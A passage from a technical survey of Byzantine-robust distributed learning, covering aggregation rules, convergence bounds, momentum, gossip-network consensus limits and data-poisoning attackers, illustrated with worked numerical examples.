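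The lower limit for MultiKrum shows how rogues can exploit a rule that selects messages by distance. Suppose two honest participants send −1, six send 0 and two rogues send a value just below 1. The rogue values are slightly closer to 0 than the honest pair's, so they get better scores, and MultiKrum keeps them and discards the honest pair. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. This is about twice the error that removing the honest pair alone would cause.

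The intervals for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these proofs do not establish that MultiKrum is more robust. They also do not determine how MultiKrum behaves when attackers are rare, because its lower bound approaches 0 and its upper bound approaches 1 as the compromised share approaches zero.

### From one update to a trained model

The second stage of the proof concerns robust gradient descent, in which the server applies an aggregation rule to the gradients in each round and takes a step in the resulting direction. Allouah and colleagues analyse it in *Robust Distributed Learning*. Let g be the average honest gradient at the current model and R the aggregated gradient that the server uses instead. Let L be the greatest curvature of the honest participants' average loss. With a step size of 1/L, one step changes that loss by at most

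(‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²)/2L.

The loss therefore falls whenever the aggregation error is smaller than the gradient itself. By the definitions of κ, G and B, the squared error ‖R − g‖² is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². If κB² is below 1, the loss must keep falling until ‖g‖² reaches κG²/(1 − κB²). Adding up the changes over T steps gives the theorem:

average of ‖g‖² over T steps ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LD/((1 − κB²)T),

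where D is the distance between the initial loss and its minimum. The second term disappears as training goes on, and the first is the residual error. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex, so it also covers neural networks, provided their curvature is limited. For networks, however, a small gradient only means that training has levelled off, and the model it has reached may still be a poor one.

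The bound applies to an average over all the models from training, so the server must still choose which one to keep. Because it cannot measure the honest gradient directly, the server in *Fixing by Mixing* keeps the model at which the aggregated gradient had the smallest norm. The proof then guarantees a residual error of at most 4κG² when B = 0.

The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the second term, where it increases the number of steps the guarantee requires. Compared with B = 0, training needs twice as many steps if κB² is 0.5 and ten times as many if it is 0.9. Attackers may therefore be able to delay training considerably even when they cannot stop it. Allouah and colleagues observed a slowdown in their experiments but left open whether any algorithm could avoid it.

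Methods that speed up training can lower the threshold. Accelerated gradient descent carries over part of its earlier movement, and the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of L/μ instead of L/μ itself, where μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L/μ is 100, it needs roughly a tenth as many steps. But in this case, Gaucher and colleagues' proof for an accelerated method requires κB² to be below about 0.1 instead of 1, so the compromised share it can tolerate is, ignoring constants, a tenth as large. Earlier proofs were stricter, requiring κB² to be below about 0.01.

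### How close practical rules come to the ceiling

A rule with the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), would reach the ceiling of 1/(2 + B²) exactly, and its residual error would match the bound in the impossibility proof up to a constant. Robust gradient descent is therefore good enough in principle, but it still lacks an aggregation rule with this coefficient.

In 2023 Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that coefficient. For the trimmed mean, and for several other rules after mixing, κ is a constant multiple of the floor as long as the compromised share stays some distance below one half. The residual error then has the right order, so if B = 0, halving a small compromised share roughly halves the error. But the constant also multiplies B² in the condition κB² < 1, which lowers the threshold. The next table gives the compromised share below which each rule has a guarantee,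 calculated by putting the upper limits on κ into that condition.

| Rule | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Clipping | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 50% | 11% | 7% |
| Medians, Krum, MultiKrum | 50% | none | none |

If B is 0, most of the rules tolerate any compromised share below one half, although the residual error grows without limit as the share approaches one half. When B is above 0, the choice of rule matters a great deal. With 100 participants, ten of them compromised, and B² = 2, an ideal rule would guarantee a residual error of G²/6 and need a third more steps than with B = 0. Clipping guarantees 2G²/3, four times as much, and needs 2.3 times as many steps as with B = 0. The trimmed mean has no guarantee, because its κB² is 1.69 and the guarantee requires a value below 1.

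The "none" in the last row may partly reflect weak proofs, but for Krum a better proof would not help. Bareilles and colleagues show that Krum's κ* is at least 1 once two participants are compromised, so κB² cannot be below 1 when B² is 1. Training with Krum may still succeed on such problems, since an attacker may be unable to cause the worst error in every round, but any guarantee would have to use more information about the problem than κ, G and B provide.

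Mixing was meant to improve the rules whose κ does not shrink with the compromised share. Allouah and colleagues prove that it turns a rule with coefficient κ into one whose coefficient is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). If 1% of participants are compromised, this reduces the bound on Krum's κ from about 6 to less than 0.6. If two of ten participants are compromised, the same formula raises the bound from 8 to 18. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that the formula gives a lower coefficient only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. Gaucher and colleagues describe a variant of mixing with a 4 in place of the 8, which raises this ceiling on f/n to one fifth.

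These calculations understate the benefit of mixing. In the example with 0s and 12s, a fifth of the participants were compromised, and mixing still halved the median's error in one case and removed it in the other. Allouah and colleagues also found in experiments that mixing greatly improved the trimmed mean, although its coefficient already had the right order without mixing. They suspect that only an analysis of average cases could explain this.

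Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of messages. Bucketing, an older method that needs less computation, sorts the messages into random groups and passes the average of each group to the aggregation rule. This makes the honest messages more alike but can halve the threshold. Suppose the server sorts ten participants into five pairs and takes the median of the pairs' averages. Three rogues in different pairs corrupt three of the five averages and control the result, although they make up only 30% of the participants.

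Since 2023, clipping has come closest to the ideal coefficient. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) had proposed centred clipping, but its guarantee used a clipping limit that depends on the spread of the honest messages, which the server does not know. Gaucher and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the limit from the ranking of the distances. With few attackers, their coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) is about twice the floor, and they know of no rule with a smaller one. It is three times the floor at a compromised share of 20%, and the guarantee ends at one third. Wang and colleagues prove that clipping with a different limit can work up to a compromised share of one half, but their coefficient at 20% is 4 instead of 1, and the server would have to estimate the honest spread to set their limit.

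Wang and colleagues also show why clipping always leaves an error. It reduces the influence of a distant message but never removes it, so rogue messages that all pull in the same direction will move the result. In one test, ten honest messages lay around the point (0, 0) and nine rogue messages lay around (10, 10). Clipping moved away from the honest average even when it started there. Their own rule, which ignores every message beyond the limit, approached the honest average. They prove that this rule tolerates any share of rogues below one half and that its residual error has the right order. However, the test suited the rule because the rogue messages were far from the honest ones, and a rogue message within the limit keeps its full influence.

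The gap between the ideal rule and the practical ones has therefore narrowed but not closed. Bareilles and colleagues prove that MultiKrum cannot close it, because its κ* is at least four times the floor whenever fewer than a third of the participants are compromised.

### How random samples give attackers cover

The theorem for robust gradient descent assumes that each honest participant computes its gradient on all of its data. When participants use small random samples instead, their gradients are noisy even if their data are alike, and an attacker can hide in that noise.

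Suppose a server trains a model with 100 participants, at most ten of them compromised. In scenario A, everyone is honest and a tenth of each participant's data contains a certain feature. Each participant draws one example per round and sends 1 if it has the feature and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 0.1. In scenario B, the 90 honest participants have no data with the feature and always send 0, while ten compromised participants always send 1. The true gradient is then 0. In both scenarios, the server receives about ten 1s and ninety 0s every round. If it doesn't use the senders' identities or messages from earlier rounds, it cannot tell the scenarios apart, and its gradient estimate will be wrong in at least one of them however long training runs.

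Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method of this kind, including gradient descent with any of the rules above. Ruan and colleagues report the result as an error at least of the order of (f/n)σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in an honest gradient.

A server that could follow individual participants would have an easy task. In scenario A different participants send 1 in each round, and in scenario B it is always the same ten. Momentum makes use of this difference without requiring the server to keep any records. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients,

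mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ,

where gₜ is its newest gradient and β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old gradients fade. In scenario A, every participant's average settles near 0.1. In scenario B, ninety averages are 0 and ten are 1, so the trimmed mean discards the ten rogues and returns the right answer.

If the true gradient hardly changes from round to round, momentum reduces the variance of the noise to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original size, which is one nineteenth for β = 0.9 and about one two-hundredth for β = 0.99. The error of a robust rule is at most κ times the spread of the honest messages, so reducing the spread also lowers this limit on the error. Compromised nodes need not compute their averages honestly, but a message that would have looked like ordinary noise without momentum is now easy to recognise as an outlier.

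A longer average also contains older gradients, which participants computed for earlier versions of the model. The proofs therefore use smaller steps for longer averages, so that the model changes little over the period the average covers. Ruan and colleagues set β to 1 − 32γL, where γ is the step size. The error caused by noise shrinks towards zero as γ does.

Noise can harm training even without an attacker, because a robust rule may treat ordinary variation as an attack. Ruan and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 honest participants who had similar data and used one example per round. Without momentum, robust rules produced a much worse model than plain averaging did, but with momentum the model was about as good.

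Momentum does not remove the error caused by differences in participants' data, but the server can limit this error without knowing who sent which message. Gaucher and colleagues point out that, without noise, a server can reach the best possible order of error even if it stores nothing between rounds.

Momentum remains the usual starting point for new methods. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines it with Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across directions. The paper cites the limits on methods without memory as a reason to use momentum, but notes that these limits do not prove that such methods fail on every problem.

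### The cost of misjudging f

Most of these rules take the number of messages to distrust as an input. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end, and Krum counts a fixed number of neighbours. The server does not know the true number, f, so the engineer has to assume a number, f̂. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when f̂ is wrong.

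Assuming too few rogues is dangerous. In the example with 0s and 12s, suppose both rogues send 1,200 but the engineer has set f̂ to 1. The trimmed mean drops one of the rogues' values and averages the other with the remaining honest ones, which gives 156 instead of 6. By sending larger values, the rogues can make the error as large as they like. Chen and colleagues prove that for any f̂, some rule tolerates f̂ rogues but has no guarantee against f̂ + 1.

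Assuming too many is safe but expensive. A rule that tolerates f̂ rogues also tolerates any smaller number, but its coefficient is then at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 participants, five of them compromised, this floor takes the following values:

| Assumed number f̂ | Floor on κ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.73 |
| 49 | 1.07 |

Assuming 40 rogues instead of five thus makes the floor 13 times as high. The floor rises because the rule has to ignore any minority of up to f̂ participants, including honest ones. Suppose 40 honest participants send 1, and the other 55 honest participants and the five rogues send 0. A rule built to tolerate 40 rogues must ignore the 1s and output 0, because the 60 participants who sent 0 may be the entire honest group. The honest average is 0.42.

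The penalty remains even without attackers, since the floor is still 0.67 when f = 0 and f̂ = 40. Chen and colleagues prove that Krum after mixing stays within a constant factor of the floor for every combination of f and f̂, but the constant is 84, so the result describes how the penalty grows better than how large it is. They find the same dependence on f̂ for complete training runs in which participants take several steps on their own data before each upload.

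Choosing f̂ is harder still when the server selects new participants every round, because the guarantee has to hold in each one, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* points out. In the earlier example of ten participants drawn from a population that is 20% compromised, the guarantee with f̂ = 2 would fail in the 32% of rounds that have three or more rogues. With f̂ = 4, the largest number a group of ten allows, it fails only in the 3% of rounds in which half or more are rogues. However, raising f̂ from 2 to 4 also raises the floor on κ from 0.33 to 1 in a typical round with two rogues.

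The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median have no setting for f̂, so an engineer cannot set it too low. But either median tolerates up to 49 rogues among 100 participants, so with five rogues its κ is at least 1.07, as the last row of the table shows. Wang and colleagues report that their truncated rule also stays robust if the engineer always assumes that about half of the participants are compromised. That removes the risk of guessing too low, but the lower bound that Chen and colleagues proved still applies.

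## Proofs for networks without a server

The aggregation rules described so far run on a server that all honest participants trust. In a gossip network, each honest participant must instead apply a rule itself to the messages it receives. Because a compromised participant can then send each neighbour something different, the limit on the share of compromised participants falls from one half to one third, and it can be much lower in sparse networks.

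### Why the ceiling falls to one third

Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that loyal generals can reach agreement using unsigned messages if and only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. The smallest impossible case has three generals, one of them a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

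Teaching slides from Imperial College London present the problem as two situations. In case A, the loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. In case B, the commander is the traitor and orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat, and lieutenant 2 truthfully reports its order to lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. Because it has to obey the loyal commander and attack in case A, it also attacks in case B. Lieutenant 2 likewise has to retreat in case B, because the commander may be loyal and lieutenant 1 may be the traitor. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things in case B.

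The same limit applies to larger groups. If 300 generals could agree despite 100 traitors, three generals could each simulate 100 of them and agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. In general, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

Averaging fails in the same way. Participant A holds the value 0, participant B holds 10, and participant C is compromised. C tells A that it holds 0 and tells B that it holds 10. A then knows of two 0s and one 10. B might be the compromised participant, in which case the honest average is 0 and A should not move. B stays at 10 by the same reasoning. The honest average is actually 5, but neither A nor B gets closer to it. A server would have received a single value from C and given A and B the same model.

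Signatures remove this weakness. If the commander signs each order and nobody can forge the signature, lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order in case A. In case B, the lieutenants compare their orders, see that the commander signed both, and fall back on a default they agreed on beforehand. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unforgeable messages, the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors.

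Signatures help less with shared models. Participants can forward the signed models they receive, so they can detect a rogue that signs two different models in the same round. But a rogue can still sign one false model and send it to everyone. The earlier example of 50 participants who report 0 and 50 who report z involves no contradictory messages, so signatures can raise the limit on the share of rogues to one half but no further.

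A reliable broadcast protocol, which ensures that all honest participants accept the same message from a given sender, has the same effect. However, the generals' problem is a broadcast problem, so a protocol without signatures needs more than two thirds of the participants to be honest. Both remedies also add messages to every round, each containing a whole model, and most gossip methods use neither remedy.

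### Why the honest share is not enough

In a sparse network, a single rogue can permanently prevent honest participants from agreeing. For example, twenty honest participants might be split into two groups of ten, with the first group holding 0 and the second holding 10. The members of each group are all linked to one another, but the only link between the groups connects participant P in the first to participant Q in the second. One rogue, linked to P and Q, tells P that it holds 0 and tells Q that it holds 10. P therefore receives ten 0s and one 10. To P, Q appears to be the rogue and all the honest participants appear to hold 0, so P stays at 0. Q stays at 10 for the same reason. The two groups never agree, even though more than 95% of the participants are honest.

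*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) gives the general condition for reaching agreement by repeated local updates that stay within the range of the honest values. The condition must hold for every way of dividing the participants into a set F of at most f suspects, two non-empty groups L and R, and a remainder C. In each division, at least one member of L must hear directly from f + 1 or more participants in R and C combined, or at least one member of R from f + 1 or more in L and C combined. The threshold is f + 1 because f reports could all come from rogues. In the example, f is 1, so P or Q would have to hear from two members of the other group, but each hears from only one. The condition also implies that n is greater than 3f and that every participant hears from at least 2f + 1 others.

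*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and co-authors, 2013) uses a related property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of participants, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the paper's method, each participant ignores up to f of the values above its own and up to f of those below. The method works if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest participant has more than f compromised neighbours. With f = 1, the example network would have to be 3-robust, which it is not, because P and Q each have only two neighbours outside their groups.

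These conditions are hard to check because they concern every possible division of the network. Even 21 participants can form more than five billion pairs of separate groups.

### A limit based on connectivity

Gaucher and colleagues instead describe the network with two numbers. The first, b, measures how exposed the honest participants are. Each honest participant's links to compromised neighbours have a total weight, and b is the largest of these totals. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of compromised neighbours that any honest participant has.

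The second number, μ2, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest participants' network, without the rogues and their links. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each participant's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. μ2 can also be defined without matrices. Each honest participant is given a number, so that the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. Each link's weight is then multiplied by the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. μ2 is the smallest possible sum of these products over all links.

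A bottleneck makes this total small. In the network with two groups of ten, if each node in one group gets +1/√20 and each node in the other gets −1/√20, only the link between P and Q joins different numbers, and the total is 0.2. Slightly different numbers lower the total to about 0.17, which is μ2. Low connectivity also slows mixing when there are no rogues, because one gossip step is guaranteed only to multiply the squared disagreement by at most 1 − ημ2, where η is the step size.

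Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee stated in terms of b and μ2 can hold unless

2b < μ2.

A guarantee here means that mixing always brings the honest models closer, on average, to the honest mean. The proof extends the example with A, B and C to three groups of m participants. Each participant is linked to everyone in their own group and to k members of each other group. One group is compromised, but nobody outside it knows which. It sends each honest group models that match that group's own, so neither honest group can safely move. Every honest participant has k compromised neighbours, so b = k, and the honest network has μ2 = 2k. The attack therefore succeeds at exactly 2b = μ2.

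The group size m does not appear in this condition. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, each honest participant has 1,000 honest neighbours and one compromised neighbour, yet the compromised participants still keep the two honest groups apart. All but one of the honest neighbours are in the participant's own group, so they have no more information about the other groups than it does.

The table applies the limit to twenty honest participants whose links all have weight 1. Its last column covers a practical clipping rule that requires 4b < μ2.

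| Network of the 20 honest participants | Honest neighbours each | μ2 | Largest b within the limit | Largest b for clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 19 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two groups of ten, five links each to the other group | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups of ten, one link each to the other group | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of ten, a single link between them | 9 or 10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
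| Ring | 2 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

In the fully connected network, the limit allows nine of the 29 participants (31%) to be compromised. For a fully connected network of any size, μ2 is n − f and b is f, so the limit becomes the familiar one third. In the ring, a single compromised neighbour makes 2b about twenty times too large. Increasing all link weights does not help, because b and μ2 grow in proportion.

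Gaucher and colleagues note that a given algorithm may not fail on this particular ring. They prove only that, for any b and μ2 outside the limit, there is some network on which the algorithm fails. A guarantee that used more information about the ring might cover it. b is also a coarse measure, since it is 1 whether one member of the ring has a compromised neighbour or all twenty do.

But a ring is not necessarily safe either. If one rogue node is linked to all twenty members, the older condition rules out agreement within the honest range. When the ring is split into two arcs of ten, no member hears from more than one member of the other arc, but the condition requires two when f = 1.

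### The clipping rule

Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule adapts the clipping described earlier to gossip. Each participant uses its own model as the starting guess and takes a single step. If links have weight 1, the clipping limit is the length of the 2b-th longest difference between the participant's model and a neighbour's, and the participant moves by η times the sum of the clipped differences.

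For example, a participant holds 0, its honest neighbours hold 1, 2 and 3, and a rogue sends 100. With b = 1 the limit is the second-longest difference, 3, so the participant treats the rogue's 100 as a 3. The clipped differences add up to 9 and, with η = 0.1, the participant moves to 0.9. It would have moved to 0.6 without the rogue, and to 10.6 with the rogue but no clipping. If the rogue had sent −100, the participant would have moved to 0.3.

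Raising the limit increases the error rogues can cause, while lowering it increases the error from cutting off what honest neighbours contribute. At most b of the 2b longest differences come from rogues, so at least b come from honest neighbours and are at least as long as the limit. The total error therefore cannot exceed the combined length of those honest differences. In the example, that combined length is 3, which equals the error in the total.

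The gap between 2b and 4b arises because the rogues' differences may be among the shorter ones, in which case the 2b longest all come from honest neighbours. If a participant could set the limit so that it affected exactly b honest neighbours, the guarantee would extend to 2b < μ2, but the participant would have to know who was honest. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any practical rule can extend the guarantee that far.

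In a fully connected network, the guarantee for clipping requires 4b < μ2, which means that fewer than one fifth of the participants may be compromised. The guarantee for a rule that discards the b longest differences, instead of shortening them as clipping does, requires 8b < μ2, or fewer than one ninth. An earlier guarantee by Wu, Chen and Ling tolerates a smaller share of compromised participants as the network grows, because its condition also multiplies b by the square root of the number of honest participants. With 10,000 honest participants, all linked to one another, it covers up to 12 compromised participants, while the guarantee for clipping covers up to 2,499.

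Below the threshold, rogues can still slow mixing. With a step size of 1/20 in the fully connected network of twenty, one clipping step reduces the average squared distance to the original honest mean by at least 80% if there is one rogue, but by at least 20% if there are four.

Repeating the step brings the honest models closer together, but each repetition also lets the rogues pull the honest average a little further from where it started. Even with one rogue in the fully connected network, the bound on the total shift is 1.25 times the initial spread. The honest participants could therefore end up agreeing on a model further from the original average than their own models were at the start.

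Training can tolerate some of this shift because new gradients keep correcting the models. Gaucher and colleagues prove that gradient descent with momentum and one clipping step per round leaves a residual error of order G²/(γ²(1 − δ)²), where δ is 4b/μ2 and γ is μ2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian. Poor connectivity therefore increases this error as well as lowering the threshold. Several clipping steps between gradients can reduce the error but require more communication.

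Delays reduce the threshold further. If a participant waited for every neighbour, a rogue could stop it by staying silent, so it has to proceed while messages with a total weight of up to b are still missing. Those messages may all be from honest neighbours, while the rogues' messages have all arrived. The basic guarantee then requires 8b < μ2, which reduces the number of rogues it covers in the fully connected network of twenty from four to two.

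### Agreement within the honest range

Classical work on consensus set a stricter goal than learning needs. It required all honest participants to end up with the same value, within the range of their starting values. For models with several parameters, this range is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the honest models. The convex hull of three models is a triangle.

The number of participants needed for this goal grows with the number of parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and three participants hold models at the corners of a triangle. If one participant is compromised, a safe answer must lie on the side joining the two honest corners. Since any of the three could be the compromised one, the answer would have to lie on all three sides, which have no point in common. With d parameters, the same problem arises with d + 1 participants at the corners of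 a d-dimensional simplex. Gaucher and colleagues cite Vaidya's proof that iterative communication cannot reach the goal with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 participants, where f is the number that may be compromised.

For a model with one parameter, this bound is the usual 3f + 1. A model with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, would need 1,000,003 participants to tolerate one compromised participant.

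Learning does not need the range requirement. In the earlier example with messages (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the coordinate-wise median (0,0,0) lies outside the triangle, so classical consensus would not allow it. But it is progress for training, because its squared distance from the average is 1/3, while that of each message is 2/3. Gaucher and colleagues require only such an improvement in the average squared distance, which is why the number of parameters does not appear in their threshold.

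### An exception to the one-third ceiling

The one-third ceiling assumes that honest participants may hold any values, such as A's 0 and B's 10. It need not apply if their data are redundant. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (Liu and Vaidya, 2024) studies participants that each know the full set of models that best fit their own data. The goal is to find the models common to all honest participants' sets. Here, 2f-redundancy means that for every wrong model, at least 2f + 1 participants have data that rule it out.

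In a fully connected network, each participant can then reject a model as soon as f + 1 participants, including itself, rule it out. For any wrong model, at least f + 1 honest participants have data that rule it out, so every honest participant rejects it. At most f participants are rogue, so they can never get a right model rejected. They cannot change either result by sending different messages to different neighbours, and an honest majority is enough.

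For sparser networks, Liu and Vaidya require a condition close to the older one. If the participants outside F are split into two groups and the first has at least f + 1 members, someone in the second must hear from at least f + 1 members of the first. Otherwise the first group may know that a model is wrong but be unable to convince the second, since f reports could all be false. They prove this for methods where participants store only their current set of models and can only remove models from it.

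Exchanging whole sets of models is practical only for simple problems. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, analyse a method in which participants exchange one model each. Every participant ignores the f models furthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then moves to the nearest of the models that best fit its own data. With redundant data, the right model is among the best-fitting models for every honest participant, so this last step never moves a participant away from it.

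Their proof covers fully connected networks and guarantees the exact answer if

f/(n − f) < (√(1 + μ/Lmax) − 1)²,

where μ is again the smallest curvature of the average honest loss and Lmax the greatest curvature of any honest loss. The right side is at most 0.17, so the guarantee covers at most 14 rogues among 100 participants. If Lmax is ten times μ, even one rogue requires at least 421 participants. Redundancy therefore allows almost half of the participants to be compromised in principle, but the guarantee for this more practical method ends below 15%.

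### Drawing new peers every round

A rogue participant's position in the network matters less if everyone's neighbours keep changing. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) have each honest participant request models from s randomly chosen peers in every round and combine them with its own using a robust rule. Requesting models prevents rogues from sending false ones to everyone in every round.

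The rule has to cope with the worst draw of peers, which can include many more compromised ones than the average draw. If 10% of a large network is compromised and a participant draws 20 peers, two of them are compromised on average, but about 4% of draws contain five or more. In a network of 1,000, nearly 40 of the 900 honest participants would have such a draw in every round, so a rule set to tolerate four compromised peers would fail for some participants every time.

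An honest majority is much easier to maintain. In a network of 100,000 participants with 10% compromised, an honest participant that draws 20 peers and counts its own model loses its honest majority only if 11 or more of those peers are compromised. This happens in about seven draws in ten million. Over 200 rounds, the 90,000 honest participants make 18 million draws, so about 13 would still fail. With 30 peers, the expected number of failures falls to about 0.07. This agrees with El Mrini and colleagues' simulation, in which 30 peers were enough for a network of the same size with the same share compromised. Such a network sends about 3 million models per round, compared with 10 billion if every participant hears from every other.

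They also prove that the number of peers needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Their formula is conservative, giving 683 peers instead of 30 for 99% certainty in this network, but making the network ten times larger adds only 69.

An honest majority in every draw does not guarantee that training succeeds. To show convergence, El Mrini and colleagues assume that κ + 1/ĥ < 1/6, where κ is the robustness coefficient of the rule and ĥ is the smallest number of honest models in any draw. Even a rule with the lowest possible κ satisfies this only if fewer than one eighth of the models in each draw are compromised. In the network of 100,000, a participant would need roughly 5,000 peers to be reasonably sure of that. Random drawing therefore does not avoid the one-third ceiling.

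Training may still work well when the guarantee does not apply. In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits reached high accuracy even though 7 of the 16 models in a draw could be compromised. The method assumes that any participant can contact any other equally easily, so it does not suit networks whose links are fixed by geography or contract.

### Identifying and cutting off rogues

Robust rules leave a residual error because they continue to accept input from compromised nodes. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to remove these nodes instead. The participants first train with an existing robust method until the honest participants' models become similar. Each participant then tests its neighbours once, disconnects from those it suspects and finishes training without a robust rule.

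For the test, each participant splits a set of its data into two random halves, computes a gradient on each, and sends both gradients to its neighbours. A neighbour estimates the typical gradient with a robust average and computes each gradient's deviation from it. If the sender is honest, the two deviations are mostly random noise, as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same one. If the sender is a rogue, whose data come from a different distribution, they tend to point the same way. The score is the inner product of the two deviations, so it is roughly symmetric around zero for honest neighbours and large and positive for rogues.

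Each participant also uses this symmetry to choose a cut-off, r. If 3 neighbours score below −r, about 3 honest neighbours probably score above r by chance. If 15 neighbours score above r, then about 3 of them, or 20%, would be honest, and cutting off all 15 would remove those too. The participant chooses the lowest r that keeps this estimated share at or below a target, which was 20% in the experiments.

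Honest participants can cut each other off by mistake as long as they remain strongly connected, meaning that information can still travel from each of them to every other. A participant that cuts off a suspect stops listening to it, but the suspect may keep listening to the participant. In a ring, an honest participant that wrongly cuts off both neighbours therefore learns from no one, although both may still learn from it. The honest participants must also have no incoming links from rogues. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if both conditions hold, the residual error disappears and training converges at the same rate as in a network without rogues, up to a constant.

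They show that strong connectivity is likely to survive in a random network where each pair of participants has a link with probability p. Roughly, the average number of honest links each participant has left after the cuts must exceed the logarithm of the number of participants. But the proof allows for many mistaken cuts. With p = 0.5, that allowance exceeds the total number of links until there are about 5,000 honest participants, so the theorem does not cover their experiments, which had 150 participants.

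In those experiments, detection became less reliable once 30% of the participants were compromised. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some honest participants may then have had more compromised neighbours than honest ones. This is unlikely at 30%, when an honest participant had on average about 52 honest neighbours and 22 or 23 compromised ones, but plausible for a few participants at 40%.

The guarantee depends on stronger assumptions than those behind clipping. All honest data must come from the same distribution, because otherwise an honest hospital with unusual patients would look compromised. Compromised participants must be in the minority, and each one's data must differ enough from honest data to stand out. A fully Byzantine participant could pass the test by sending honest gradients and attack afterwards, when its neighbours mix models by plain weighted averaging.

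Wrongly suspecting an honest participant does less harm if suspects are cut off only some of the time. Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, give each link a probability of staying active in the next round. The probability is 1 while a neighbour's messages stay within a set tolerance and falls as they deviate further. When a link is inactive, each participant adds the link's weight to the weight of its own model, so the cut does not shift the average.

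Participants also clip each model they receive so that it lies within a fixed distance of their own. If A holds 0, B holds 10 and the distance is 4, A treats B's model as 4 and B treats A's as 6. They move towards each other by the same amount, so their average stays at 5. If clipping limits differ between participants, as in Gaucher and colleagues' rule, honest participants may shift their own average.

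Dezhboro and colleagues prove that if the links to rogue nodes are never active and the honest nodes' average loss is strongly convex, the only remaining error comes from random sampling of the data. If those links are sometimes active, the rogue nodes add to the error, and the proof again needs a limit on the total weight of their links.

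## Proofs for attackers who can only corrupt data

A Byzantine participant can send any message, but many real attackers have less freedom. In data poisoning, a compromised participant follows the training procedure correctly but uses false data. It must choose these data before training starts, and every gradient it sends must be the true gradient of some data set. In label poisoning, a narrower case, the attacker can change only the labels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of users who mark spam as legitimate so that their organisation's filter learns to let it through.

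Data poisoning is also harder to detect. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that a participant who corrupts only its data can hand over the whole data set and prove that it did every calculation correctly. Where people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a post is abusive, it can also insist that its data are honest.

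### The ceiling stays at one half

The ceiling of one half also applies to attackers who can only corrupt data, because its proof requires only false data. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove that when f of the n participants have false data, no gradient-based method can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n) · G²/μ. They also show that momentum with a trimmed mean reaches this order even against arbitrary messages, provided the compromised share stays some distance below one half. If only the data turn out to be false, a server that defends against arbitrary messages therefore has an error guarantee at most a constant factor worse than the best possible.

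False data may also be spread across all participants. If b of every participant's m examples are false, they add an error of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one participant's data. Suppose a tenth of all examples in a network are false. The error is proportional to 0.1 · G² if a tenth of the participants hold all the false examples, and to 0.1 · σ² if every participant holds an equal share. Concentrated poisoning therefore does more harm when data varies more between participants than within each participant's data set. When the false examples are spread evenly, no participant is wholly compromised, so a threshold on the number of compromised participants does not apply.

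### Turning a false gradient into false data

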